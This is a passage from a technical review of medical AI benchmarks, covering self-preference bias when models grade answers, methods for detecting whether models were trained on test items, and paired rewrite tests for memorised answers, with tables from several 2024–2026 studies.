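The medical evidence for grading bias is much stronger than for writing bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations, it averaged 0.5 to 0.6 places.

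A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, so testing for bias requires comparing the rank it gives that answer with the ranks other models give it. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of head-to-head comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked it first, so most of that preference was deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet still ranked it higher than the other models did. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures disagreement with other models, not with doctors.

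Hiding the models' names evidently doesn't prevent the bias. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, and removing the list of grading criteria made almost no difference.

Breaking a grade into yes-or-no criteria doesn't prevent self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on HealthBench's medical conversations. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than the majority verdict of five large models did, after correction for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9 more, and the two Llama models showed no such preference.

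The crossed table works for graders too. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) lists the scores that different graders gave to model-written reports of rare diseases. Three of the graders were also among the systems tested:

| System tested | Gemini grades | Claude grades | GPT grades | Estimated self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **78.8** | 75.0 | 72.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | **75.1** | 70.8 | 1.3 |
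| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 75.8 | **74.8** | 1.9 |

The last column uses the method from the invented example. The two estimates behind each figure differ by about 1.5 points, so the individual values are rough. Still, Gemini ranked its own system first, while the other two graders and a fourth from the Qwen family ranked GPT-5.4 above it.

### Remedies and what they cost

Using several rewriters is the most effective remedy in *SILENCER*. Its models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their answers after reading the others' answers. The method then mixes the question sets, giving more weight to those that agree best with the combined benchmark. In maths, the first three steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the sets equally reduced it to 0.022, and weighting them reduced it to 0.014. With an equal mix, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three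 generators to 0.008 with seven. The whole method uses about 30% more tokens.

Mixing cases from several rewriters reduces self-bias but doesn't remove it. If each rewriter wrote a third of the cases in the invented example, A would lead B by 3 points, close to the correct 4. But A, B and C would each still gain 1 or 2 points over a fourth model that had written none of the cases.

Dividing the source cases among three rewriters costs little more than using one, because the number of cases to write and review stays the same. Measuring self-bias costs more, because every rewriter has to rewrite the same cases. At LiveClin's prices, two extra versions of 400 cases would cost about $1,800 to write and $18,000 for physicians to review. A builder could measure self-bias on only a sample of the cases, but the margin of error would be larger.

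Having a second model reword the first model's cases is a weaker option. In *SILENCER*, rewording alone reduced self-bias by about a tenth in maths and not at all in commonsense reasoning. Xu and colleagues warn that the second model may add its own biases, and rewriting a medical case again could also lose facts.

Using a rewriter from outside the tested set costs no extra money, but the builder must either settle for a weaker rewriter or leave a strong model out of the test. Models related to the rewriter should be left out too. Ansari and colleagues took the same precaution with their simulated patient, using a Mistral model because they tested no others from that company. If a benchmark will stay in use, the builder should publish the rewriter's name so that users can recognise related models released later.

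Fixed answers are the cheapest protection against grading bias. Where a benchmark needs free text, three graders from different companies cost about three times as much as one, and Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Ignoring each grader's verdicts on its own company's models can create a new error. If the GPT grader is stricter than the rest, as it was in *MedCaseAgent*, leaving it out only for GPT's answers would raise GPT's average. The builder can avoid this by correcting for each grader's strictness before leaving out any verdicts, or by choosing graders from companies whose models are not being tested.

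## Detecting whether models have seen medical test items

Benchmark developers who rewrite old items to avoid contamination also need to know whether models were trained on the originals. Some tests compare a model's answers on original and altered items, but five kinds of detector use the items as published.

| Detector | What the tester needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The model's training data | Misses paraphrases |
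| Completing an item | Only the model's replies | Misses items that the model learned without memorising the wording |
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for every possible next word | Flags text that is merely predictable |
| Item order | The model's probabilities for the items | Misses items that the model saw in a different order |
| Training cut-off | Items from before and after the model's training data ends | Mistakes harder items for unseen ones |

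### Text overlap, and why a paraphrase escapes it

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. The tester flags every item that shares a set number of consecutive words, often 13, with the training data. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely do this.

The search also finds only near-copies. The gout case begins: "A 52-year-old man came to the emergency department with pain and swelling of the right big toe, which had woken him at 3 a.m." Suppose a revision website retells it as "A man of 52 seeks emergency care after a swollen, painful right great toe wakes him at 3 a.m." and then gives the diagnosis. The longest run of words the two versions share is "him at 3 a.m.", so a 13-word search misses the paraphrase, even though a model trained on the website has learned the answer. A four-word search would find it, but would also flag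 many unrelated patients.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training text medical models reproduce. Methods that allow for changes in wording found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation as exact matching did.

Searching for similar meaning instead of identical words can catch paraphrases, but it also flags cases that are merely similar. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) ran a comparable search on images, checking test images against 1.85 million figures from medical articles. In SLAKE-En, a medical image question set, one comparison method flagged 19.8% of the images and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. When the team looked at all 20 flagged images, 19 matched the same kind of scan of a different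 patient, and one was a possible duplicate. A text search could likewise flag two vignettes about different patients with gout, so someone has to read the flagged pairs.

### Asking the model to finish an item

A tester without access to the training data can give the model the first half of an item and compare its continuation with the real second half. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 180 exam questions and twelve models. One prompt named the dataset, and the other described the text only as a medical exam question. If a model had memorised the dataset, the name might help it recall the wording, but the average overlap with the real text barely changed, at 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. Only 10 of 2,160 completions matched the real text nearly word for word when the prompt named the dataset, and 4 when it did not.

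This is less reassuring than it looks, because Li and colleagues ran a similar test on models that had definitely trained on the questions. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of questions from MedQA's training set and checked whether it reproduced 30 consecutive tokens. In a second test, they removed one answer option and asked the model to supply it.

| Model | Fine-tuned on MedQA? | 30-token match | Exact missing option |
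|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Not disclosed | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Not disclosed | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Meditron 7B | Yes | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B, retrained by the team | Yes | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Med-Llama-3 8B | Yes | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B, as released | Yes | 18.2% | 17.3% |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Meditron and the retrained PMC-LLaMA were both fine-tuned on these questions, yet they reproduced the text no more often than Llama 2. A model can therefore learn from a test item without being able to reproduce it. Only the released PMC-LLaMA reproduced the text more often, perhaps because its developers trained it on the questions for too long.

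Asking models to supply a missing answer option separates them somewhat better, but they can sometimes guess the option without having seen the question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B produced the exact option for 14.2% of questions before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, and for 18.8% afterwards. The 14.2% could come from earlier exposure to the questions or from skill at inventing plausible wrong answers. LLaMA's 2.8% is the best available baseline, because its fine-tuning data is public and doesn't include MedQA. But its earlier training could have included some of the questions, and a weaker model would also guess fewer options correctly.

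Completion tests work better on long documents. Me-LLaMA, trained on notes from MIMIC-III (an older version of the MIMIC hospital database), reproduced 30-token runs in 15.3% of tests, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. Benchmark builders who use hospital records should therefore run completion tests. After further fine-tuning, Meditron still reproduced most of the passages it had memorised earlier, so fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem.

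Low overlap between a model's completion of a test item and the real text is hard to interpret without a comparison. He, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *MedFact*, a Chinese fact-checking benchmark, from a company's unpublished medical texts. Nine models tried to complete the second half of each item, and their overlap with the real words stayed below 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. He and colleagues conclude that the models had largely not seen the benchmark. The private source is good evidence for that, but the completion test adds little because it included no text that the models were known to have seen. Language models had also paraphrased the items, so a model that remembered an original could have completed it in the original words and still scored low.

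### Rebuilding a question from its answer options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tried a harder completion task, in which they showed models only the answer options and asked for the question. A judge model then assessed whether the generated question tested the same knowledge as the original. The test used 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a bank of practice questions for American licensing exams).

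The last two columns of the table give each model's ordinary multiple-choice accuracy on the questions it could and couldn't rebuild.

| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy on rebuilt questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.2% | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% |
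| Mistral Large 3 | 20.9% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.3% | 88.7% | 83.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 15.5% | 86.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13.8% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 11.1% | 79.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% |

On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could rebuild. When they had to answer without seeing the options, the gap was 14.5 points.

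Either memory or inference could explain these results. Given the options gout, septic arthritis, pseudogout and cellulitis, a medical student could write a question about a red, swollen joint without having seen the original. The paper's checks mostly support inference. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 120 successful reconstructions, and both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found a distinctive detail from an original question, but this check is weaker because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details.

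The link between rebuilding a question and answering it correctly also disappears when models are compared on the same question (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no link). So the 7.4-point gap arises mainly because some questions are easier both to rebuild and to answer.

The most useful control would be a set of newly written questions that no model could have seen. If Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 25% of those, its 26.8% rate on published questions would be almost no evidence of memorisation. If it rebuilt only 5%, memorisation would probably explain most of the difference. The paper mentions a negative control with newly written questions, but its supplement gives no reconstruction rates for them. The reported controls test the judge, which accepted 119 of 120 paraphrased questions and rejected all 156 mismatched pairs. These results show that the judge can recognise a match, but they don't show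 how a model produced it.

Even if memory caused the whole gap, it would have raised Qwen's score by only 1.6 points, from 88.0% on the questions it couldn't rebuild to 89.6% on all of these questions. The effect could be larger, though, because a model might remember the answer to a question it can't rebuild.

### Token probabilities and Min-K%++

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training on a text raises the probabilities the model gives to that text's tokens, so unusually high probabilities can be a sign that the model was trained on the text.

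Most words in fluent text are easy to predict, so their average probability is weak evidence of whether a model has seen the text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages over only the least probable tokens, the lowest 20% in that study. An unseen vignette usually contains a few words with low probability under the model, and training on the vignette would raise their probability.

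Min-K%++ also takes account of how predictable each position is. A patient's age has a low probability in any vignette because many other ages are possible, so a low probability there isn't informative. In the notation of *Gap-K%* (2026), each token gets the score

z_t = (log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ_t) / σ_t

Here x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is the text before it. The mean μ_t is the average log-probability of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and σ_t is the corresponding standard deviation. The text's score is the mean of its lowest k% of z values, and a higher score suggests that the model has seen the text.

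For example, suppose only four words could come next, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −3 and −3, with a weighted mean of −1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83. z is then 0.90 if the text continues with the most likely word and −1.51 if it continues with one of the two least likely. For a text of 50 tokens with k = 20, the score is the mean of the ten lowest z values.

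The calculation needs the model's raw output scores for its whole vocabulary (*From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, 2026). Nananukul and Kejriwal couldn't use this kind of test because their closed models and the services they used didn't provide token probabilities.

The original Min-K% is also too inaccurate to show whether a model has seen a single test item. Its average AUROC was 0.72, which means it scored a seen text higher than an unseen one only 72% of the time. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) suggests that Min-K%++ may become less accurate when the unseen comparison texts closely resemble the training texts. This could well be a problem for medical benchmarks, because exam vignettes follow a standard pattern.

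### How BLIP-2 removed two signals

Xu and colleagues applied Min-K%++ to four models that answer questions about medical images. For each question, they subtracted the median score of the other three models from each model's score. On SLAKE-En, two of the models, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, exceeded the median by more than 100 on about 24% of the questions. These two models also had the same 25 highest-scoring questions, when chance would produce an overlap of less than one. Both appeared to have trained on the benchmark.

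The team then added BLIP-2, a general image model from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions.

| Model | SLAKE-En questions over the threshold | Top 25 shared with BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 19.8% | – |
| CheXagent | 19.2% | 25 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 19.6% | 25 |

BLIP-2 showed both signals as strongly as the suspected models. This happened because the other two models in the comparison group gave low scores throughout the benchmark, which pulled the median down. Many questions then looked suspiciously easy for the remaining models, especially those with short answers such as "yes" or the name of an organ. In a simulation with no contamination, the same calculation flagged 30.7% of items for a clean model.

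CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision may still have trained on SLAKE-En, but these two signals can't show it. Without BLIP-2, the audit would have reported contamination in two models based on predictable answers. Xu and colleagues had interpreted the results that way in an earlier draft, but they retracted that interpretation.

### Does the model prefer the published order?

Benchmarks usually come as a file with the items in a fixed order. A model that has never seen the file should have no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The exchangeability test checks this:

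1. Calculate the model's score for the items in their published order.
2. Shuffle the items many times and calculate a score for each new order.
3. Count the shuffled orders that score at least as high as the published one.

The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that did at least as well as the published order) ÷ (1 + the total number of shuffles). For Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En, Xu and colleagues found that 4 of 10,000 shuffles did so, giving p = 0.0005. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, another general model, did not score significantly better on the published order than on the shuffles (p = 0.31 and 0.97), so the Qwen2.5-VL result is the audit's best evidence of contamination in a held-out test set.

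The test misses contamination if developers shuffled the items before training. It also misses items that appear separately online, because a model could have seen every MedQA question that way without seeing the benchmark's file.

False alarms occur when the order of questions in a file follows a pattern. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the results suggested that LLaVA-OneVision had seen the questions in their published order (p = 0.002), but they suggested the same of BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016). This is probably because the file groups questions by source image. Xu and colleagues withdrew this finding too.

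Their result for a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another set of image questions, is harder to judge. The test detected an apparent preference for the published order in all five medical and general models but not in BLIP-2, which the team calls its strongest evidence that the test works in medicine. But when the team sorted the items by answer length, the test again flagged the same five models but not BLIP-2. No model is likely to have trained on the items in that order, so something other than memory can trigger the test. BLIP-2 is a poor control here because it doesn't seem to respond to that other factor. The audit also reshuffled saved scores for individual items instead of running the models on each new order, so it could find patterns in the file but couldn't directly test whether a model had learned that one item follows another.

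Contamination is still plausible, because the public copy contains only a training set and developers had every reason to use it.

### Scores before and after a training cut-off

Another approach is to compare a model's accuracy on items published before and after its training cutoff. This works with closed models, and Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend reporting the two scores separately. As with GPT-5 on LiveClin, though, a model may score lower on newer items because it had seen the older ones, or only because the newer ones are harder or need newer medical knowledge.

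An older model can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model whose training data ends in January 2026 scores 80% on cases from 2025 and 70% on cases from spring 2026. An older model, whose training data ends in 2024, couldn't have seen either group and scores 66% and 60%. The later cases therefore seem to be about 6 points harder, which leaves 4 points that contamination might explain. With 400 cases in each group, each model's drop has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so those 4 points could easily be chance.

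A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that an item is new to the model. The MedBullets questions have been online since April 2022, and the oldest model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested came out in July 2024. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on the older MedQA, but the models had had time to see both, so the gap alone doesn't show that MedQA was contaminated. Similarly, a rewritten case may be new even though its source is years old, so the builder should go by the date when the source first appeared.

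### Detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers usually develop contamination detectors on large collections of similar text, using models with published training data. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three detectors under conditions closer to a real audit. Across 25 models, the detectors were correct in 201 of 335 tests (60%).

The first detector, LLM Dataset Inference, combines weak signals, such as token probabilities, from many items to test whether a suspect set looks more familiar to the model than a comparison set that wasn't in its training data. The two sets must otherwise be alike. They were alike in tests on subsets of a large, well-documented training collection, and the detector was right 28 times out of 32. But it also wrongly flagged the training sets of MMLU and DROP, two general benchmarks, as training data for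 three versions of the OLMo 2 model. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it picked up differences in style or difficulty between the benchmarks' training and test sets.

The second detector, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has a small model write the comparison set so that an existing one isn't needed. With 2,000 texts per set, the generated text was so unlike the real text that the detector was right in only 12 of 32 tests. With far more data to train the generator, it was right in 23. Most medical benchmarks, including MedQA's test set, are too small for this method.

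The third, CoDeC, shows the model another item from the same dataset before the item being checked. This normally helps a model predict new text but may not help with text it has memorised. CoDeC could tell broad types of data apart, but it gave similar scores to the training and test sets of the same benchmark.

Dataset inference and CoDeC both performed poorly on seven medical models. Dataset inference failed to detect the MedQA training set in any model and detected the MedMCQA training set in four. It correctly found that none of the models had been trained on the test sets, which brought its total to 18 right answers out of 28. CoDeC got 11 right, with inconclusive results counted as wrong. Always answering "not trained on it" would have got 14 right.

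Even the four successes on MedMCQA may be partly due to a difference between its sets. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) found that dental questions make up 29.4% of MedMCQA's official development set but only 5.1% of its training set. If the sets compared in the audit differed in a similar way, the detector may have responded partly to the subject of the questions.

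### What a positive or negative result is worth

Every detector needs a reference that contamination can't have affected. BLIP-2 was the reference on SLAKE-En, but the reconstruction test had none. For a closed model, the best reference is usually a set of newly written questions that match the published ones in topic, length and style. The tester should keep these questions private and use them soon, because sending them to a company's model may expose them. For an open model, the reference can also be an older model whose training data ends before the benchmark appeared.

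A negative result from one detector is weak evidence, even with a good reference. In the medical tests by Zarzecki and colleagues, dataset inference missed 10 of the 14 training sets that the models had used and flagged none of the 14 test sets. At those rates, if a builder thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a benchmark, a negative result lowers that chance only to 42% (10 ÷ (10 + 14)).

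When a detector finds no sign that a model has seen a benchmark, the benchmark's builder can check how much that result means by running the detector on text the model has definitely seen, such as a published fine-tuning set of similar questions. If the detector flags that text but not the benchmark, contamination becomes less likely. If it flags neither, the result is not evidence either way.

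## Using altered cases to test for memorised answers

A model that has memorised the answer to a published question may depend on the question's exact wording. If so, it should do worse when testers reword the question without changing its meaning, while a model that works out the answer should do about equally well on both versions. Testers can also make this comparison with closed models, because they need only the model's answers to both versions.

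A paired comparison gives the size of the drop. Finding its cause is harder, because memory is only one of several possible explanations.

### Other causes of a drop, and ways to hide one

A model may score lower on a rewritten case because the rewrite is harder than the original, or because the model is sensitive to wording even when it has seen neither version. Xiao and Cheng (2026) found an extreme case on HellaSwag, a general test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases than on the originals.

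*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) summarises that result and also simulates how often such differences cause false alarms. The simulation applied a test that treats the original and its rewrites as interchangeable to audits of 200 questions with no contamination. The test raised a false alarm in 32% of audits when the rewrites were 5 points harder than the originals, and in 69% when they were 8.8 points harder.

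A model can also remember an item without showing any drop:

- The memory may survive the paraphrase. A model that has learned "the man whose toe woke him at 3 a.m. had gout" can still use this when the sentence changes.
- The rewrite may be easier. If memory adds 6 points to the score on the originals and clearer wording adds 6 points to the score on the rewrites, the two scores are equal. Majurski and Matuszek's rewrites raised accuracy by an average of 13 points, enough to hide a large memory effect.
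- The model may have trained on paraphrases. In Xiao and Cheng's data, models trained on a paraphrased test did better on the paraphrases than on the originals.

### Subtracting the drop of a clean model

As in the comparison before and after a training cut-off, an older model that can't have seen the originals can serve as a reference. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Original cases | Rewritten cases | Drop |
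|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Reference | 66% | 61% | 5 points |

The reference model lost 5 points even though it had not memorised the original cases, so memorisation could account for only 3 of the 8 points the suspect model lost.

Subtracting points assumes that a harder rewrite costs every model the same number of points. That may be wrong for models with different scores, so it is worth repeating the calculation in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is accuracy:

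- Suspect: 1.386 − 0.944 = a drop of 0.442
- Reference: 0.663 − 0.447 = a drop of 0.216
- Remainder: 0.442 − 0.216 = 0.226

If the suspect model had lost only 0.216 in log-odds, it would have scored 76.3% on the rewritten cases. It actually scored 72%, so this method leaves 4.3 points unexplained instead of 3. The log-odds method assumes that rewriting multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Testing several reference models of different abilities would show which assumption fits better.

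Both versions of the calculation also assume that the reference model was not trained on the originals, that neither model was trained on the rewrites, and that rewriting would affect both models' scores equally if neither had memorised any items. The last assumption is the weakest, because an older reference model may handle unusual wording less well. Its score would then drop too much, and the calculation would underestimate how much the suspect model had memorised.

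A remainder of 3 points could be due to chance. Under the same assumptions as in the crossed training experiment, the margin of error on the remainder is again about 6 points with 400 cases, and about 3.5 points even with all 1,273 MedQA test questions.

The ideal comparison is with a copy of the same model that has not seen the test questions, but researchers usually have one only when they contaminate the model themselves. In *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on half of the test questions from GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (a broad knowledge test). They then had GPT-4 rewrite the questions that a detector flagged as familiar, and tested both the contaminated model and the original on the same rewrites.

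| Model | GSM8K original | GSM8K rewritten | MMLU original | MMLU rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test | 40.1% | 30.9% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| Untouched | 12.6% | 13.3% | 45.7% | 44.0% |

The untouched model's scores barely changed, so harder rewrites can't explain most of the contaminated model's drop. The maths comparison is weaker than it looks, because a score of only 12.6% can't fall far. Zhu and colleagues also suspected that the untouched model had already seen some of MMLU.

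Rewriting the leaked questions removed only part of the leak's effect. The contaminated model scored 18.6% on the half of the maths questions left out of its training, which the team had matched in difficulty to the leaked half. It scored 28.8% on the leaked half after the team had rewritten every question. By that comparison, about 10 of the 21.5 points it had gained from the leak remained after rewriting.

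When many models are tested, some will show a drop by chance. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models on original and rephrased olympiad problems. One model, o1-mini, scored 4.0 points lower on the rephrased problems, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. That drop is significant on its own, but not after correcting for 12 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 12 independent tests on models that had not memorised the problems would give at least one false positive 46% of the time.

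### CleanScore's private control questions

It is hard to find a reference model that has not seen the test questions and is also comparable to the suspect model. *CleanScore* instead compares the suspect model's results on published questions with its results on rewrites of them. A language model rewrites each question twice, keeping the facts, numbers and answer. The question's score is the suspect model's result on the original (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its average result on the two rewrites. For example, if the model gets the original and one rewrite right, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average score over all questions is called the public-form advantage.

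The method then repeats this on unpublished control questions. Each has a first version, which stands in for the original, and two new versions written under the same rules. The model can't have memorised any of them, so a gap between versions shows the effect of rewriting alone. Researchers call this a negative control.

The published and control questions may not respond to rewriting in exactly the same way. The tester therefore chooses an allowance, called the transport radius, for how far their ordinary gaps might differ. Suppose the public-form advantage is between 2 and 10 points, the control gap is between −2 and 4 points, and the radius is 2 points:

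- The ordinary gap on the published questions could be anywhere from −4 to 6 points.
- The lowest possible effect of exposure is 2 − 6 = −4 points.
- The highest possible effect is 10 − (−4) = 14 points.

The model clearly does better on the published wording, but the result is compatible with exposure having no effect. If both starting intervals have 97.5% confidence and the radius is large enough, the final interval has at least 95% confidence. Choosing the radius requires judgement, so Opoku and Banahene report results for several values.

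One audit tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Across the ten combinations of model and test, the advantage on the public form of the questions ranged from −2.5 to 4.5 points, and none of the ten results differed clearly from zero. The upper limit on the advantage was about 5 points or less in four combinations, and the highest upper limit was 21 points.

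These results don't rule out a moderate advantage. *CleanScore* reports one only if both the original interval and the one adjusted for the controls exclude zero. In simulations with only 60 maths and 40 science control questions, this test detected a planted 10-point advantage in 5% of maths audits and 11% of science audits. Opoku and Banahene recommend at least as many control questions as audited ones. They have planned but not run a maths audit with 800 published and 900 control questions, which should detect a 10-point advantage in any of the five models at least 95% of the time.

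### Checks on faulty rewrites

If a rewritten case loses a fact, a model's score can drop in a way that is mistaken for evidence that it had memorised the original answer. *CleanScore* uses several checks against this, some of which would work for medical cases.

Before testing, a script confirmed that each rewrite kept the original's answer and, in maths, its numbers. For the science questions, it also checked that the answer options were unchanged and that the wording had changed enough. Twelve science rewrites were too close to their originals and were redone. In a medical case, such a script could detect a changed temperature but not a missing "no bacteria", so it can't replace checking that every fact in the original appears in the rewrite and vice versa.

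After testing, Opoku and Banahene checked for faulty rewrites by looking for questions that several models got right in the original and wrong in both rewrites. A faulty rewrite should affect many models, whereas the questions a model has memorised should vary from one model to another. In maths, four questions showed this pattern in at least two models, close to the 3.4 expected by chance. In science, three did, compared with 0.7 expected by chance. They found no missing information in those three, but one had an ungrammatical rewrite. They also looked for rewrites that several models solved after missing the original, since those might contain a hint, and found no more than expected by chance.

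This check takes little extra work because it uses results the tester already has. It can miss a fault that affects only one model, and several models could have memorised the same popular question, so someone still has to read the flagged items.

The script also failed to detect some near-copies among the maths rewrites. For 21 of the 200 questions, at least one "fresh" version differed from the original by only a few words. Excluding those questions changed each model's result by at most 1.3 points.

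The limit on answer length cut off 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's maths answers. Raising the limit lifted its score on the originals from 71% to 93%, but its public-form advantage stayed close to zero. If the rewrites had led the model to write longer answers, the old limit could have lowered its score on them, and the drop could have been mistaken for a sign of memorisation.

### How much of a planted leak disappears from view

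Opoku and Banahene tested how much memorisation such an audit can detect by training four small models on the original wording of 100 of the audited maths questions. They kept the other 100 out of training as a comparison. The table shows how much more accuracy changed on the training questions than on the others, averaged over four training runs per model.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Gap visible to the audit |
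|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.5 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 points | 36.1 points | 9.9 points |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 points | 21.3 points | −3.3 points |
| Average | 25.2 points | 19.2 points | 6.0 points |

On average, 76% of the gain carried over to rewrites that the models had never seen (95% interval 50% to 113%). An audit that compares originals with rewrites can't detect the part of the gain that carries over. It would have found no sign of contamination in a StableLM model that had trained on half of the questions.

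The leaks were deliberate and concentrated, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the 76% may not apply to a frontier model that was trained on a question once among trillions of words. Part of OLMo's large gain arose because its score fell less on the leaked questions than on the others, after the training damaged its general maths ability. Multiplying the invented example's remaining 3 points by about four would therefore be the wrong correction. Even the experiment's own interval allows any factor of two or more.

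On the science questions, the audit missed the leak because the rewrites kept the answer options word for word. After StableLM trained on each question followed by the text of the correct option, it gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewritten ones, where it could still pick the answer it had memorised. When the team reworded the options as well, the gain fell to about 20 points over four runs, which shows that memorisation still raised the score even after a complete rewrite.

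Keeping an exam's original answer options is a good way to avoid length cues in a medical benchmark. A builder can score models on those options and use a second version, with reworded options of similar length, to test whether the models have memorised answers.

Writing entirely new questions avoids reusing wording and answers that a model may have memorised. On GSM1k, a set of new maths problems in the style of GSM8K, some model families scored up to 8% lower than on GSM8K, while others scored almost the same. But a drop can also mean that a model was trained too heavily on one type of problem, without memorising any particular question.

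### Brand names in place of generic ones

Medical researchers have altered exam questions in several ways and often interpreted the resulting drops in scores as signs of memorisation. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RABBITS, a dataset that replaces generic drug names with brand names, such as ibuprofen with Advil. Physicians removed questions in which the swap introduced an error, leaving 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

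Accuracy fell by an average of 4%. Llama 3 70B, for example, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match brand and generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so an inability to match them seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The team also searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for short word sequences from the questions, and found matches for 99% of MedQA's test set and 34% of MedMCQA's. If the models had relied on memorised wording, swapping the drug names should have lowered their scores more on MedQA, but the larger drop was on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that contamination explains this, presumably because a model can still answer a well-memorised question after the drug name changes. They also suggest that memorisation may explain the models' fragility in general. The comparison can't test for memorisation if both large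 and small drops count as signs of it.

One tested model did have known training data: OLMo 1.7 7B was trained only on Dolma. Its accuracy did not fall on MedQA but dropped from 40.9% to 37.9% on MedMCQA. However, it scored only 31.2% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%, so it can't have memorised many of the answers despite the 99% overlap.

If a model scores lower when brand names replace generic drug names, the added difficulty explains the drop at least as well as memorisation does. Brand names are rarer than generic ones in training text, and a model that can match the two names in a quiz may still fail to connect them in the middle of a long case.

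### Removing the right answer

The largest drops come from deleting the correct option. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68:

| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Drop |
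|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a drop suggests pattern matching. But the task changes. In the original gout question, a model only has to judge that gout fits better than septic arthritis, pseudogout and cellulitis. Once gout is removed, the model has to be confident enough to reject all three other diagnoses, even though one may fit fairly well. Models may also avoid "none" options because these are seldom correct in exams.

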